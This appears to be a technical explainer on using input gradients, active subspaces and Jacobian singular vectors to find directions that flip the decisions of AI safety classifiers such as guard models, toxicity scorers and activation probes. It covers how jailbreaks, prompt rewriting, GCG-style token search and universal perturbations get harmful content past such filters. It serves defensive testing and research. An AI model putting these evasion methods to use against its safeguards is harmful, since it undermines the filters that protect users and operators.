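# Gradient-based search for the input directions that change a safety classifier's decision

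## What is a safety classifier, and what is a direction in its input?

A safety classifier is a model, or part of one, that scores text or an image as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers with chatbots, image generators and comment sections, where software allows or blocks each item based on its score. The score is a function of the input that is differentiable almost everywhere, so testers can use calculus, rather than trial and error, to find which small changes to the input raise or lower the score fastest. Each such change has a direction, which is a unit vector along which the input moves. Defenders compute these directions to learn how small a change would make a filter's correct decision wrong, and attackers can use the same calculation to look for inputs that the filter misses.

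### Kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a separate language model that checks a chatbot's inputs, outputs, or both. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement as a function that labels each request as either "safe" or one of several risk categories. If the label is "safe", the chatbot answers as usual; otherwise, the system returns a fixed refusal.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, 2023) set the pattern that later guard models followed. The researchers took Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The resulting model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the chatbot's. Its first output word is "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers had it assess the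 two sides separately because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

The guard models that *AprielGuard* (2025) covers range from an 86-million-parameter prompt classifier to a 12-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes up to eight billion parameters, and according to *TRACE* (2026) it was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Google's image classifier, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), computes an image's score for a single policy from the likelihoods that the model answers "yes" and "no".

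Toxicity scorers are older and simpler. The best known is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which has scored short texts from 0 to 1 since 2017. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool. Some of these papers use it both to filter language models' training data and to grade the finished models. The last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

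A third kind, the probe, is a small classifier, sometimes a single weighted sum, that takes as input the vectors a chatbot already computes at its intermediate layers. It needs no language model of its own, so it adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate model with four billion parameters. In the Anthropic system they describe, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% in a month of live traffic, to a larger classifier.

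A chatbot may refuse a request even without a separate filter. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) propose that safety training embeds a classifier in the model that decides which requests to refuse. In four models, they found that the intermediate vectors for safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters, most clearly before the last layer. They also trained small classifiers on the early layers to predict the full model's refusals. The best of these reached an F1 score above 80% using as little as 20% of the model (F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that were predicted). The early layers therefore contain information that predicts refusal, but this alone doesn't establish that refusal depends on one separable component.

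### Scores, thresholds and errors

A guard model outputs words, but there is a number underneath. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work and use just two of these logits:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}(x)} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}(x)}}$$

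The system blocks input *x* when *p*<sub>unsafe</sub> reaches a threshold *t*. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, *s* = *z*<sub>unsafe</sub> − *z*<sub>safe</sub>. It is one half at *s* = 0 and rises with *s*.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or missed harm, is a harmful item that scores below the threshold, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores of harmful and harmless items never overlap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats this trade-off as the main consideration in practical guard design, because a guard that reacts to alarming keywords catches many harmful prompts but also blocks legitimate questions.

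Operators usually care most about false alarms because nearly all traffic is harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. At those rates, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless requests. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much harm got through.

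A safety classifier's score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. Hartmann and colleagues warn against reading Perspective's scores this way, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike real comment sections. There is also no single correct threshold. Ding and colleagues had annotators grade texts by severity, then set a strict, a moderate and a loose boundary between safe and unsafe. Even with a threshold chosen separately for each regime, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% from the strict regime to the loose one. Whether a change to an input changes the decision therefore depends on the threshold, and a direction that moves an item across one operator's threshold may leave it well short of another's.

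### From a sentence to a score

When a guard model receives the harmless question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. This might produce eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The model then looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. If each embedding has 4,096 coordinates, the question becomes 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers.

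Layer by layer, the model turns this row of eight vectors into another row of eight. These intermediate vectors are the activations. The embedding of "knife" is the same in a recipe and in a threat, but its activation a few layers up also depends on the words before it, here "sharpen" and "kitchen". After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix and obtains its logits. With −2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", *s* is −5 and *p*<sub>unsafe</sub> is about 0.007, so the question passes. (In practice the policy text and instructions surround the question and make the input much longer, but the user controls only the question.)

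A probe branches off earlier. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, it takes the activation *x<sub>j</sub>* at each of the *n* positions in one middle layer, forms a weighted sum with a learned vector *w*, and averages:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

### The input gradient

The input gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes with each input coordinate, when that coordinate moves a little and the others stay put:

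$$g(x) = \nabla_x s(x) = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

For the knife question at the embedding level, the gradient *g* has 32,768 entries, and one backward pass through the model, the same procedure used in training, computes all of them. A small step of length ε along a direction *u* changes the score by approximately ε *g*·*u*. This product is largest when *u* points along the gradient, most negative when *u* points the opposite way, and zero when *u* is perpendicular to it.

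For example, suppose a probe on two coordinates computes *s* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − 4*x*<sub>2</sub>, with its threshold at 0. The gradient of *s* is (3, −4), which has length 5. An input that scores 2 is on the harmful side.

- A step of length 0.4 directly against the gradient, along (−0.6, 0.8), lowers the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2 and puts the input exactly on the threshold.
- A step of the same length that only reduces *x*<sub>1</sub> lowers the score by 1.2, and the system still blocks the input.
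- A step along (0.8, 0.6) does nothing, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

This probe is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input. Most classifiers are not linear in their inputs. If the formula were *s* = *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − 4*x*<sub>2</sub>, the gradient would be (2*x*<sub>1</sub>, −4), which is (3, −4) where *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1.5 and (−3, −4) where *x*<sub>1</sub> is −1.5. Increasing *x*<sub>1</sub> slightly would raise the score at the first point and lower it at the second. A guard model's gradient at one sentence likewise describes how the score changes only near that sentence. Finding directions that matter across many inputs requires combining many gradients, for instance into an active subspace, the span of the directions in which the score varies most on average. Even the linear probe's gradient is fixed only in activation space. Its gradient with respect to the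 embeddings, computed back through all the layers in between, varies from sentence to sentence.

### Tokens, embeddings and activations as places to make a change

Any user can change tokens by rewriting the text, but tokens are discrete, so nothing lies halfway between "knife" and "spoon". With a vocabulary of 32,000, an eight-token question has about 256,000 versions that differ in one token. Each of these changes is a jump of fixed size, whereas the gradient describes only the effect of very small steps.

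Embeddings are continuous, so a researcher can move one by any amount in any direction. The researcher must run the model to do this, because a chat window accepts only text. The result almost never matches the embedding of any token, because the embedding table has only 32,000 rows. Methods such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) therefore use the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, which they then evaluate exactly. Images pose less of a problem because a user can upload almost any grid of pixel values, up to rounding, and so can closely follow a direction in pixel space.

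Someone who runs the model can also edit activations in the middle of the computation, typically by adding a multiple of one fixed vector at every position. This is called activation steering, and it skips all the layers below the edit. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering. They start from the fact that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the activations those prompts cause are isolated points in a continuous space.

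Mishra and colleagues must still show that steering does not land on one of these points by chance. They take the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces without steering. For common transformer designs, this distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. They show that it is not zero everywhere, so randomly drawn initial weights give an exact match with probability zero. An earlier result on how training preserves such properties extends this to trained models. The proof covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, which is the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts. Even a vector built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

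Mishra and colleagues then tried it on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. They searched the whole vocabulary one position at a time, which recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. When they took the nearest tokens instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

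The theorem is about exact equality, but a prompt only has to move the score across the threshold to flip a safety decision. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can come to a steered state, and their proof does not cover models with rounded weights, although a test on one such model gave the same result. They also found prompts that made a model refuse less while its activations moved further from the steered ones. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts change a model, and that a method that sets the strength separately for each token comes closer but still falls short of prompting on complex instructions. A direction in activation space therefore identifies something that affects the decision inside the model, but showing that text can have the same effect requires a separate test.

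### Access, attack success and the reason for searching

Someone with white-box access to a model can use its weights and gradients, while someone with black-box access sees only its outputs, which may include the score or just the final decision. Anyone can have white-box access to Llama Guard, because Meta published the weights. People outside Google have only black-box access to Perspective and to the probes in Gemini.

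A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training or filter should block. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a false negative and the refusal of a harmless request as a false positive. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs that achieve the attack's goal. For a filter facing only harmful prompts, Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, compute this rate as one minus the detection rate. A version of Llama Guard 3 detected 253 of their 282 jailbreak prompts, so the attack success rate was 10.3%.

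Papers report different outcomes, sometimes under the same name. Lin and colleagues count any prompt that the filter fails to flag. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues check whether the model complied, regardless of the quality of its answer. In tests with human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. A filter can look much weaker under the first definition than under the last.

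Defenders search for failures because error rates on ordinary test data are averages over inputs that nobody chose with the filter in mind, while an attacker can choose inputs to get past it and keep trying. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe missed 8.58% of short attack prompts, but 42.46% after another language model had rewritten them. The rewriting used no gradients, and an automatic check confirmed that the new prompts still drew harmful answers. Unfamiliar wording alone can also cause more errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the accuracy of the best of ten guard models fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, and suspected that the public prompts had leaked into its training data.

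A gradient search looks for the nearest failure instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. With full access to the model, however, it can also find failures that no user could trigger by typing. Tests through the text interface can miss failures, because they reveal only those that the testers' effort happens to reach. Mishra and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report the two results separately.

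## How do gradients find the directions that matter most?

An input gradient describes only one input, so a tester looking for a classifier's general weak points needs a direction that matters for many inputs. The usual method is to find the small vector that would change the scores most on average if it were added to every input in a collection.

### From many gradients to one direction

Let *f* be the classifier's score and *v* the shift. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, look for the *v*, no longer than some limit δ, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

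$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(f(x+v)-f(x)\big)^2\right]$$

The symbol E stands for the average over the inputs *x*. Because of the square, a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 count equally and can't cancel. When *v* is short, the change in the score is close to the gradient's product with *v*, so the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f^{\top}v)^2\right]=v^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}\right]v=v^{\top}Cv$$

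The matrix *C* is the average outer product of the gradients. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average product of the gradient's *i*-th and *j*-th coordinates. Since *C* is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretch factors are the eigenvalues λ<sub>1</sub> ≥ λ<sub>2</sub> ≥ …, none of which is negative.

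Any *v* of length 1 is a mixture *a*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … whose squared coefficients add up to 1. Substituting the mixture gives

$$v^{\top}Cv=\lambda_1a_1^2+\lambda_2a_2^2+\cdots$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is largest when all the weight is on λ<sub>1</sub>. The best direction is therefore the top eigenvector *w*<sub>1</sub>, and the best shift of length δ is either δ*w*<sub>1</sub> or −δ*w*<sub>1</sub>.

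The active subspace is the span of the top few eigenvectors. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) took the name from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis and supplied a theory with error bounds. Constantine and colleagues wanted to approximate engineering simulations that had many inputs (100 in their test case) and took a lot of computation to run. Their approximation needed less computation and depended on only a few combinations of the inputs. Cui and colleagues used active subspaces to make neural networks smaller and to build universal perturbations, which changed far more decisions than random vectors did in their image experiments.

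Testers of filters want to know how many decisions change, but that count jumps from one value to the next and has no useful gradient. Cui and colleagues therefore use the squared change in score instead. This measure ignores how far each input is from the threshold. Suppose one input scores 10 above the threshold with a slope of 3 along some direction, and another scores 0.1 above it with a slope of 1. The first adds nine times as much to the average squared change, but a step of 0.2 that lowers both scores changes only the second input's decision.

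The choice of output *f* also matters. The gradient of the probability *p*<sub>unsafe</sub> equals the gradient of the logit difference *s* multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is about 0.0066 for the knife question, where *s* = −5, and 0.25 at the boundary, where *p* = 0.5. After squaring, an input on the boundary counts about 1,400 times as much as the knife question when their gradients of *s* are equally long. An average based on *p* therefore mostly describes inputs the classifier is unsure of, while an average based on *s* gives confident decisions full weight. Cui and colleagues use the training loss, which penalizes wrong answers. In a two-way classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this gives little weight to confident correct decisions and full weight to confident mistakes.

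### What the eigenvalues measure

Constantine and colleagues show that each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of *f* along its eigenvector:

$$\lambda_i=\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f^{\top}w_i)^2\right]$$

The square root of λ<sub>*i*</sub> is thus a typical slope in that direction. The eigenvalues sum to the mean squared length of the gradient, so λ<sub>1</sub> divided by that sum is the share of the classifier's average sensitivity that lies along *w*<sub>1</sub>.

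Take a score that depends on two coordinates and has the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) at two inputs. Then

$$C=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes. One direction, (1, 0), holds 90% of the sensitivity.

A linear probe is the extreme case: the probe with gradient (3, −4) at every input has eigenvalues 25 and 0, so all its sensitivity lies along (0.6, −0.8). That direction stays the same if a curve then turns the weighted sum into a probability. Constantine and colleagues call any such function a ridge function and point out that a single gradient, taken anywhere, is enough to find its one active direction. A whole guard model is not a ridge function of its embeddings, so finding its most important directions takes many gradients.

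### How many directions to keep

Cui and colleagues keep the smallest number of directions *r* that satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_m}\geq 1-\epsilon$$

where *m* is the number of coordinates and ε is a tolerance that the user picks. In the two-coordinate example, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps one direction and a tolerance of 0.05 keeps both.

These counts depend on the exact rule. For the seventh layer of an image network, which has 16,384 neurons, Cui and colleagues report that 36 directions are enough at a tolerance of 0.05. But the formula they use compares the square roots of the two sums, so it allows almost 10% of the sensitivity to be left out. Elsewhere they report that 50 directions at that layer leave out 6%. Either way, a few dozen directions cover most of the layer's sensitivity.

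They found a slower decline in a network with skip connections, where each layer adds its result to its input. They suspect the skip connections are the cause, because adding the input puts an identity matrix into every layer's derivative and makes a small set of dominant directions less likely. Language models also have skip connections, so a handful of directions may not be enough for a guard model.

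Others choose the number of directions based on the task. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) look for concepts in the activations of language models. They keep one direction per layer to detect toxic prompts, two for a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, and six for a problem with six categories. Constantine and colleagues keep as few as their substitute function allows. If λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are almost equal, though, reporting the top direction alone makes little sense, because every mixture of the two directions is nearly as good and a slightly different sample of inputs may return a different one.

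### The error from the directions left out

Suppose a tester keeps *r* directions and ignores the rest. The best guess at the score is then *F*(*x*), the average of *f* over all inputs that agree with *x* along the kept directions. Constantine and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-F)^2\right]\leq K\,(\lambda_{r+1}+\cdots+\lambda_m)$$

where *K* depends only on the region and distribution of the inputs. The proof is short. Among inputs that agree along the kept directions, the error *f* − *F* averages zero. A standard result, the Poincaré inequality, states that the variance of a function can't exceed a constant times its mean squared slope. Here only the slopes along the ignored directions matter, and their mean squares are exactly the eigenvalues left out.

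The function *f* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>/2 illustrates the bound. Its gradient is (3, *x*<sub>2</sub>), which equals the two gradients of the example at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1. If both coordinates follow independent standard normal distributions, *C* again has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and *K* is 1. Keeping only the first direction gives *F* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1/2. The mean squared error is 0.5, which is within the bound of 1 and small compared with the function's variance of 9.5.

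In practice the eigenvectors are estimates, and errors in them cost more than one might expect. If the estimated set of eigenvectors differs from the true set by at most η, measured by the matrix norm of the difference, the bound becomes

$$K\left(\eta\sqrt{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_r}+\sqrt{\lambda_{r+1}+\cdots+\lambda_m}\right)^2$$

The large eigenvalues now enter as well. With η = 0.1, the bound in the example rises from 1 to 1.69.

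The theorem has two serious limits for safety classifiers. First, it concerns averages, but an attacker needs only one input that works. A direction along which the slope is 10 at one input in 1,000, and zero everywhere else, has an eigenvalue of only 0.1, so someone following the rules above would probably drop it. Second, the theorem assumes inputs spread over a continuous region, while real prompts are isolated points in embedding space. The eigenvalues computed from a set of prompts are still the correct mean squared slopes at those prompts, but the theorem's error bound does not apply to them.

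### When the gradients disagree in sign

Now reverse the whole of the second gradient, so that the pair is (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The matrix is

$$C=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

exactly as before. The top direction is still (1, 0) and still holds 90% of the sensitivity, but a step along it now raises one score at a rate of 3 and lowers the other at the same rate. Stepping the opposite way only swaps the two inputs. The cause is the square in the original problem: a gradient *g* and its reverse −*g* have the same outer product, so *C* is the same whichever way each gradient points.

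The mean gradient supplies the missing information. For the pair (3, 1) and (−3, 1) it is (0, 1), so a small step along (0, −1) lowers both scores, at a rate of 1. For the pair (3, 1) and (3, −1) it is (3, 0), which lies along the top eigenvector. In general, if *ḡ* is the mean gradient,

$$v^{\top}Cv=(\bar g^{\top}v)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\nabla f^{\top}v)$$

The first term on the right is the sensitivity due to the inputs' average slope, and the second is the sensitivity due to differences between their slopes. Along (1, 0), the 9 splits into 9 + 0 for the pair with equal slopes and 0 + 9 for the pair whose slopes cancel. A tester who reports a top eigenvector can therefore also report how consistent the slopes are along it, as the ratio of (*ḡ*·*w*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> to λ<sub>1</sub>. The ratio is 1 if every input has the same slope along *w*<sub>1</sub>, and 0 if the slopes cancel.

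Using the mean gradient alone would also lose information. For the second pair, it shows a slope of 1 but not that both scores are three times as sensitive to another coordinate. *C* is the better choice for measuring how fragile the decisions are, while the mean gradient over harmful inputs only is better for finding one shift that makes a filter miss many of them.

Sometimes neither the mean gradient nor *C* singles out a direction. If *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and the inputs are the four corners (±1, ±1), the mean gradient is zero and *C* is the identity matrix, even though *f* changes steeply in some direction at each corner.

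Standard software for principal component analysis can miss the most important direction because it usually subtracts the mean first. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1) and (3, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the software returns (0, 1), which has 10% of the sensitivity, and discards (1, 0), which has 90%. Constantine and colleagues therefore describe *C* as an uncentred covariance.

### The calculation step by step

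All the gradients must have the same coordinates, but text prompts differ in length. Beaglehole and colleagues use only the activation at the last token, which has the same number of coordinates for every prompt. Another way is to take the gradient with respect to a single vector added at every position. By the chain rule, this gradient is the sum of the gradients at the separate positions.

1. Collect *M* inputs and run one backward pass for each to get its gradient.
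2. Stack the gradients as the columns of a matrix *G* and divide by √*M*, so that *GG*<sup>⊤</sup> is the estimate of *C*.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of *G*, which writes it as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of *C*, and the squares of the singular values are its eigenvalues.
4. Keep the top *r* directions, and compare each with the mean gradient.
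5. Move the inputs a short way, recompute the gradients there, and repeat.

The third step works from the stacked gradients without building *C*. The knife question has 32,768 coordinates, so *C* would have more than a billion entries, while 200 stacked gradients have about 6.6 million.

It is less clear how many gradients are enough. Constantine and colleagues note that estimating a matrix *C* with no zero eigenvalues takes at least as many gradients as there are coordinates. They suspect that far fewer are enough when only a few directions matter, and Cui and colleagues used 100 or 200 images. The sample can fail badly when the function varies only in a small part of its domain, because the gradients may all come from the flat part. For example, if a filter reacts sharply to a rare phrase, gradients from ordinary prompts may contain no trace of that phrase.

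If even *G* is too large for memory, Cui and colleagues use a streaming version called frequent directions, which stores only *r* columns at a time. After each decomposition, the program subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values. This sets the last column to zero, and the program puts the next gradient there.

With room for two columns, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have squared singular values 18 and 2. Subtracting 2 leaves the single column (4, 0). Suppose the next gradient is (3, 1) again. The stored columns now give the first matrix below, and the full sum of outer products is the second:

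$$\begin{pmatrix}25&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}27&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

They differ by 2 in each direction, so their eigenvectors are identical. When there are more coordinates than columns, the match is only approximate, but storage grows with *mr* instead of *m*<sup>2</sup>.

The last step is necessary because *f* is not linear. For example, *f* = 1.5*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub> has the gradients (3, 1) at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and (−3, 1) at *x*<sub>1</sub> = −1. After both inputs move by (1, 0), their gradients are (6, 1) and (0, 1), and the top direction changes from (1, 0) to about (0.99, 0.17). The slopes along the first coordinate also no longer have opposite signs, because one has doubled and the other has become 0.

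To build a universal perturbation, Cui and colleagues repeat the calculation at the shifted inputs, leaving out those whose decision has already changed. They try adding a step in either direction along the new top eigenvector, and shorten the step until one of the two resulting shifts changes more decisions than the previous shift did. If the total shift grows longer than δ, they scale it back. They call the method heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best shift.

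### Principal components and single gradients

Principal component analysis applies the same algebra to the data instead of the gradients. Its top direction is the one along which the inputs vary most, regardless of how the classifier responds to them. Cui and colleagues illustrate the difference with *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1 on inputs spread evenly over the unit square. The active direction is (1, −1)/√2, and a step of 0.3 along it changes *f* by 0.42. Their first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, and a step along it leaves *f* unchanged. They do not subtract the mean from the data; if they did, the square would have no preferred direction. Principal components do show where real inputs vary, which *C* does not, and a very sensitive direction may lead to inputs that nobody would ever send.

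When *C* is computed from a single input, its top direction is the gradient at that input, which may be a poor guide to other inputs. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) compared single gradients with averages for locating the pixels that an image classifier relies on. The test images were eight pixels square, and a four-pixel shape in each marked its class. The score measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

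| How the shape appears | Single gradient | Average over training images | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place, multiplied with a noisy background | 0.090 | 0.337 | 0.060 |
| Random place and rotation | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.061 |

Averaging removed noise when the shape stayed in one place, but when the shape moved, it blurred the map until it was barely better than chance. An alarming word can occur anywhere in a prompt, so averaging each position separately would probably cause the same blurring, which is a reason to prefer one vector shared by all positions.

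In another of Katakam's tests, the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, and none of the maps overlapped well with the shape. Katakam attributes this to gradients that cancel in expectation. But squared gradients can't cancel, and the brightest pixel of the averaged map fell inside the shape 50% of the time, compared with 5% for a random map. All these averages use only the diagonal of *C*, which ranks single coordinates. For the probe with gradient (3, −4), the diagonal holds 9 and 16. It omits the −12 entry, which shows that the two coordinates must move in opposite directions.

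### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, had already built universal perturbations from derivatives, but from those of a hidden layer. The Jacobian *J*(*x*) is the matrix of rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel. They look for the *v* that maximises

$$\sum_j\lVert J(x_j)\,v\rVert_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert v\rVert_p=1$$

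where *p* and *q* set how to measure the size of the shift and of its effect. With *p* = *q* = 2, both are ordinary lengths, and the answer is the top eigenvector of the summed matrices *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*. If the layer has just one output, the score, then *J* is the gradient written as a row and the method coincides with the active subspace. Khrulkov and Oseledets set *p* to infinity, which limits the change to each pixel separately, and *q* to 10. Their answer too is defined only up to its sign.

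For 64 images and one early layer, the stacked Jacobian would take about 30 terabytes to store. The power method avoids storing it by starting from some vector and repeatedly multiplying that vector by *J* and then by *J*<sup>⊤</sup>, rescaling as it goes (with an extra adjustment when *p* or *q* is not 2). Automatic differentiation computes both products without writing out the matrix.

Perturbations computed from those 64 images changed the predicted class of more than 40% of 50,000 test images on each of three networks, and of 60% on one. The paper reports that an earlier method needed roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates.

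A direction that disturbs a hidden layer does not always change the decision. In the network where the result reached 60%, the best layer had a singular value of 785. A later layer had a larger one, 3,064, but reached only 52%. This can happen, for example, if a network's hidden outputs are 10*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and its score uses only the second. The top singular vector is then (1, 0), and moving the input in that direction has no effect on the score. Differentiating the score, if it is available, is therefore a better way to study a particular filter's decision.

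### The average gradient outer product

Researchers who study how networks learn features also use the matrix *C*, which they call the average gradient outer product (AGOP). *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) credits it to statistical work going back to Härdle and Stoker in 1989, two decades before Russi's thesis.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose that training makes *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*, where *W* is a layer's weight matrix, proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's input. They prove this only for special training schemes, but across 121 ordinary classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

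In one experiment, a network trained to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces was right 90.79% of the time, but the AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. A safety classifier could likewise depend on something that merely accompanies harm in its training data, and the AGOP's top directions may reveal it.

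The same group turned the idea into a training method, the recursive feature machine. It fits a simple predictor, computes the predictor's AGOP, rescales the inputs to give more weight to the sensitive directions, and repeats. Beaglehole and colleagues apply it to activations with labels such as harmful and harmless, and use the AGOP's top eigenvectors at each layer as directions for the concept. Because the gradients come from a new predictor trained on the activations, they show which directions help that predictor tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A further test is needed to show that the language model's own decision depends on those directions.

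Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign of each eigenvector so that activations from positive examples project further along it. This is enough for detection, but it can fail when someone adds the vector to the activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads in several models that align with examples of a concept but reliably suppress the concept when added.

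In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) found that directions learned by fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour effectively but detected the relevant concepts only slightly better than random directions did. Correlation with labels is therefore weak evidence about which way a direction moves a decision. The mean gradient of the decision is better evidence for small steps. For larger steps, the reliable check is to step both ways along the direction and measure the score.

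## How much stronger is a gradient direction than a random one?

A short step along the gradient changes a classifier's score about √*n* times as much as an equally short step in a typical random direction, where *n* is the number of input coordinates. A prompt's embeddings can have tens of thousands of coordinates, so this factor can be in the hundreds. However, the factor is a ratio of slopes. The two directions often differ much less in the share of decisions they change, and long or repeated random steps can change many decisions.

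### The slope in a random direction

Let *g* be the gradient and *u* a random unit vector, with every direction equally likely. The slope along *u* is *g*·*u*, which averages zero because *u* and −*u* are equally likely. The square root of its average square is therefore a better measure of its typical size.

To find this, turn the axes so that the first one points along the gradient. Then *g*·*u* is the gradient's length times *u*<sub>1</sub>. The squares of the *n* coordinates of *u* add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/*n*. Therefore

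$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g^{\top}u)^2\right]=\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[u_1^2\right]=\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{n}$$

and the typical slope is the gradient's length divided by √*n*.

In two dimensions the difference is small. The probe with gradient (3, −4) has a slope of 5 along the gradient and a typical slope of 5/√2, or about 3.5, in a random direction. But a prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each has *n* = 81,920 coordinates in total, so the typical random slope is about 1/286 of the gradient's length. At this size the random slopes nearly follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of random directions have a slope smaller than 1/143 of the gradient's length.

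The same calculation applies to noise. Independent noise of typical size σ in every coordinate has a length of about σ√*n*, but it changes the score only about as much as a gradient step of length σ, because nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient.

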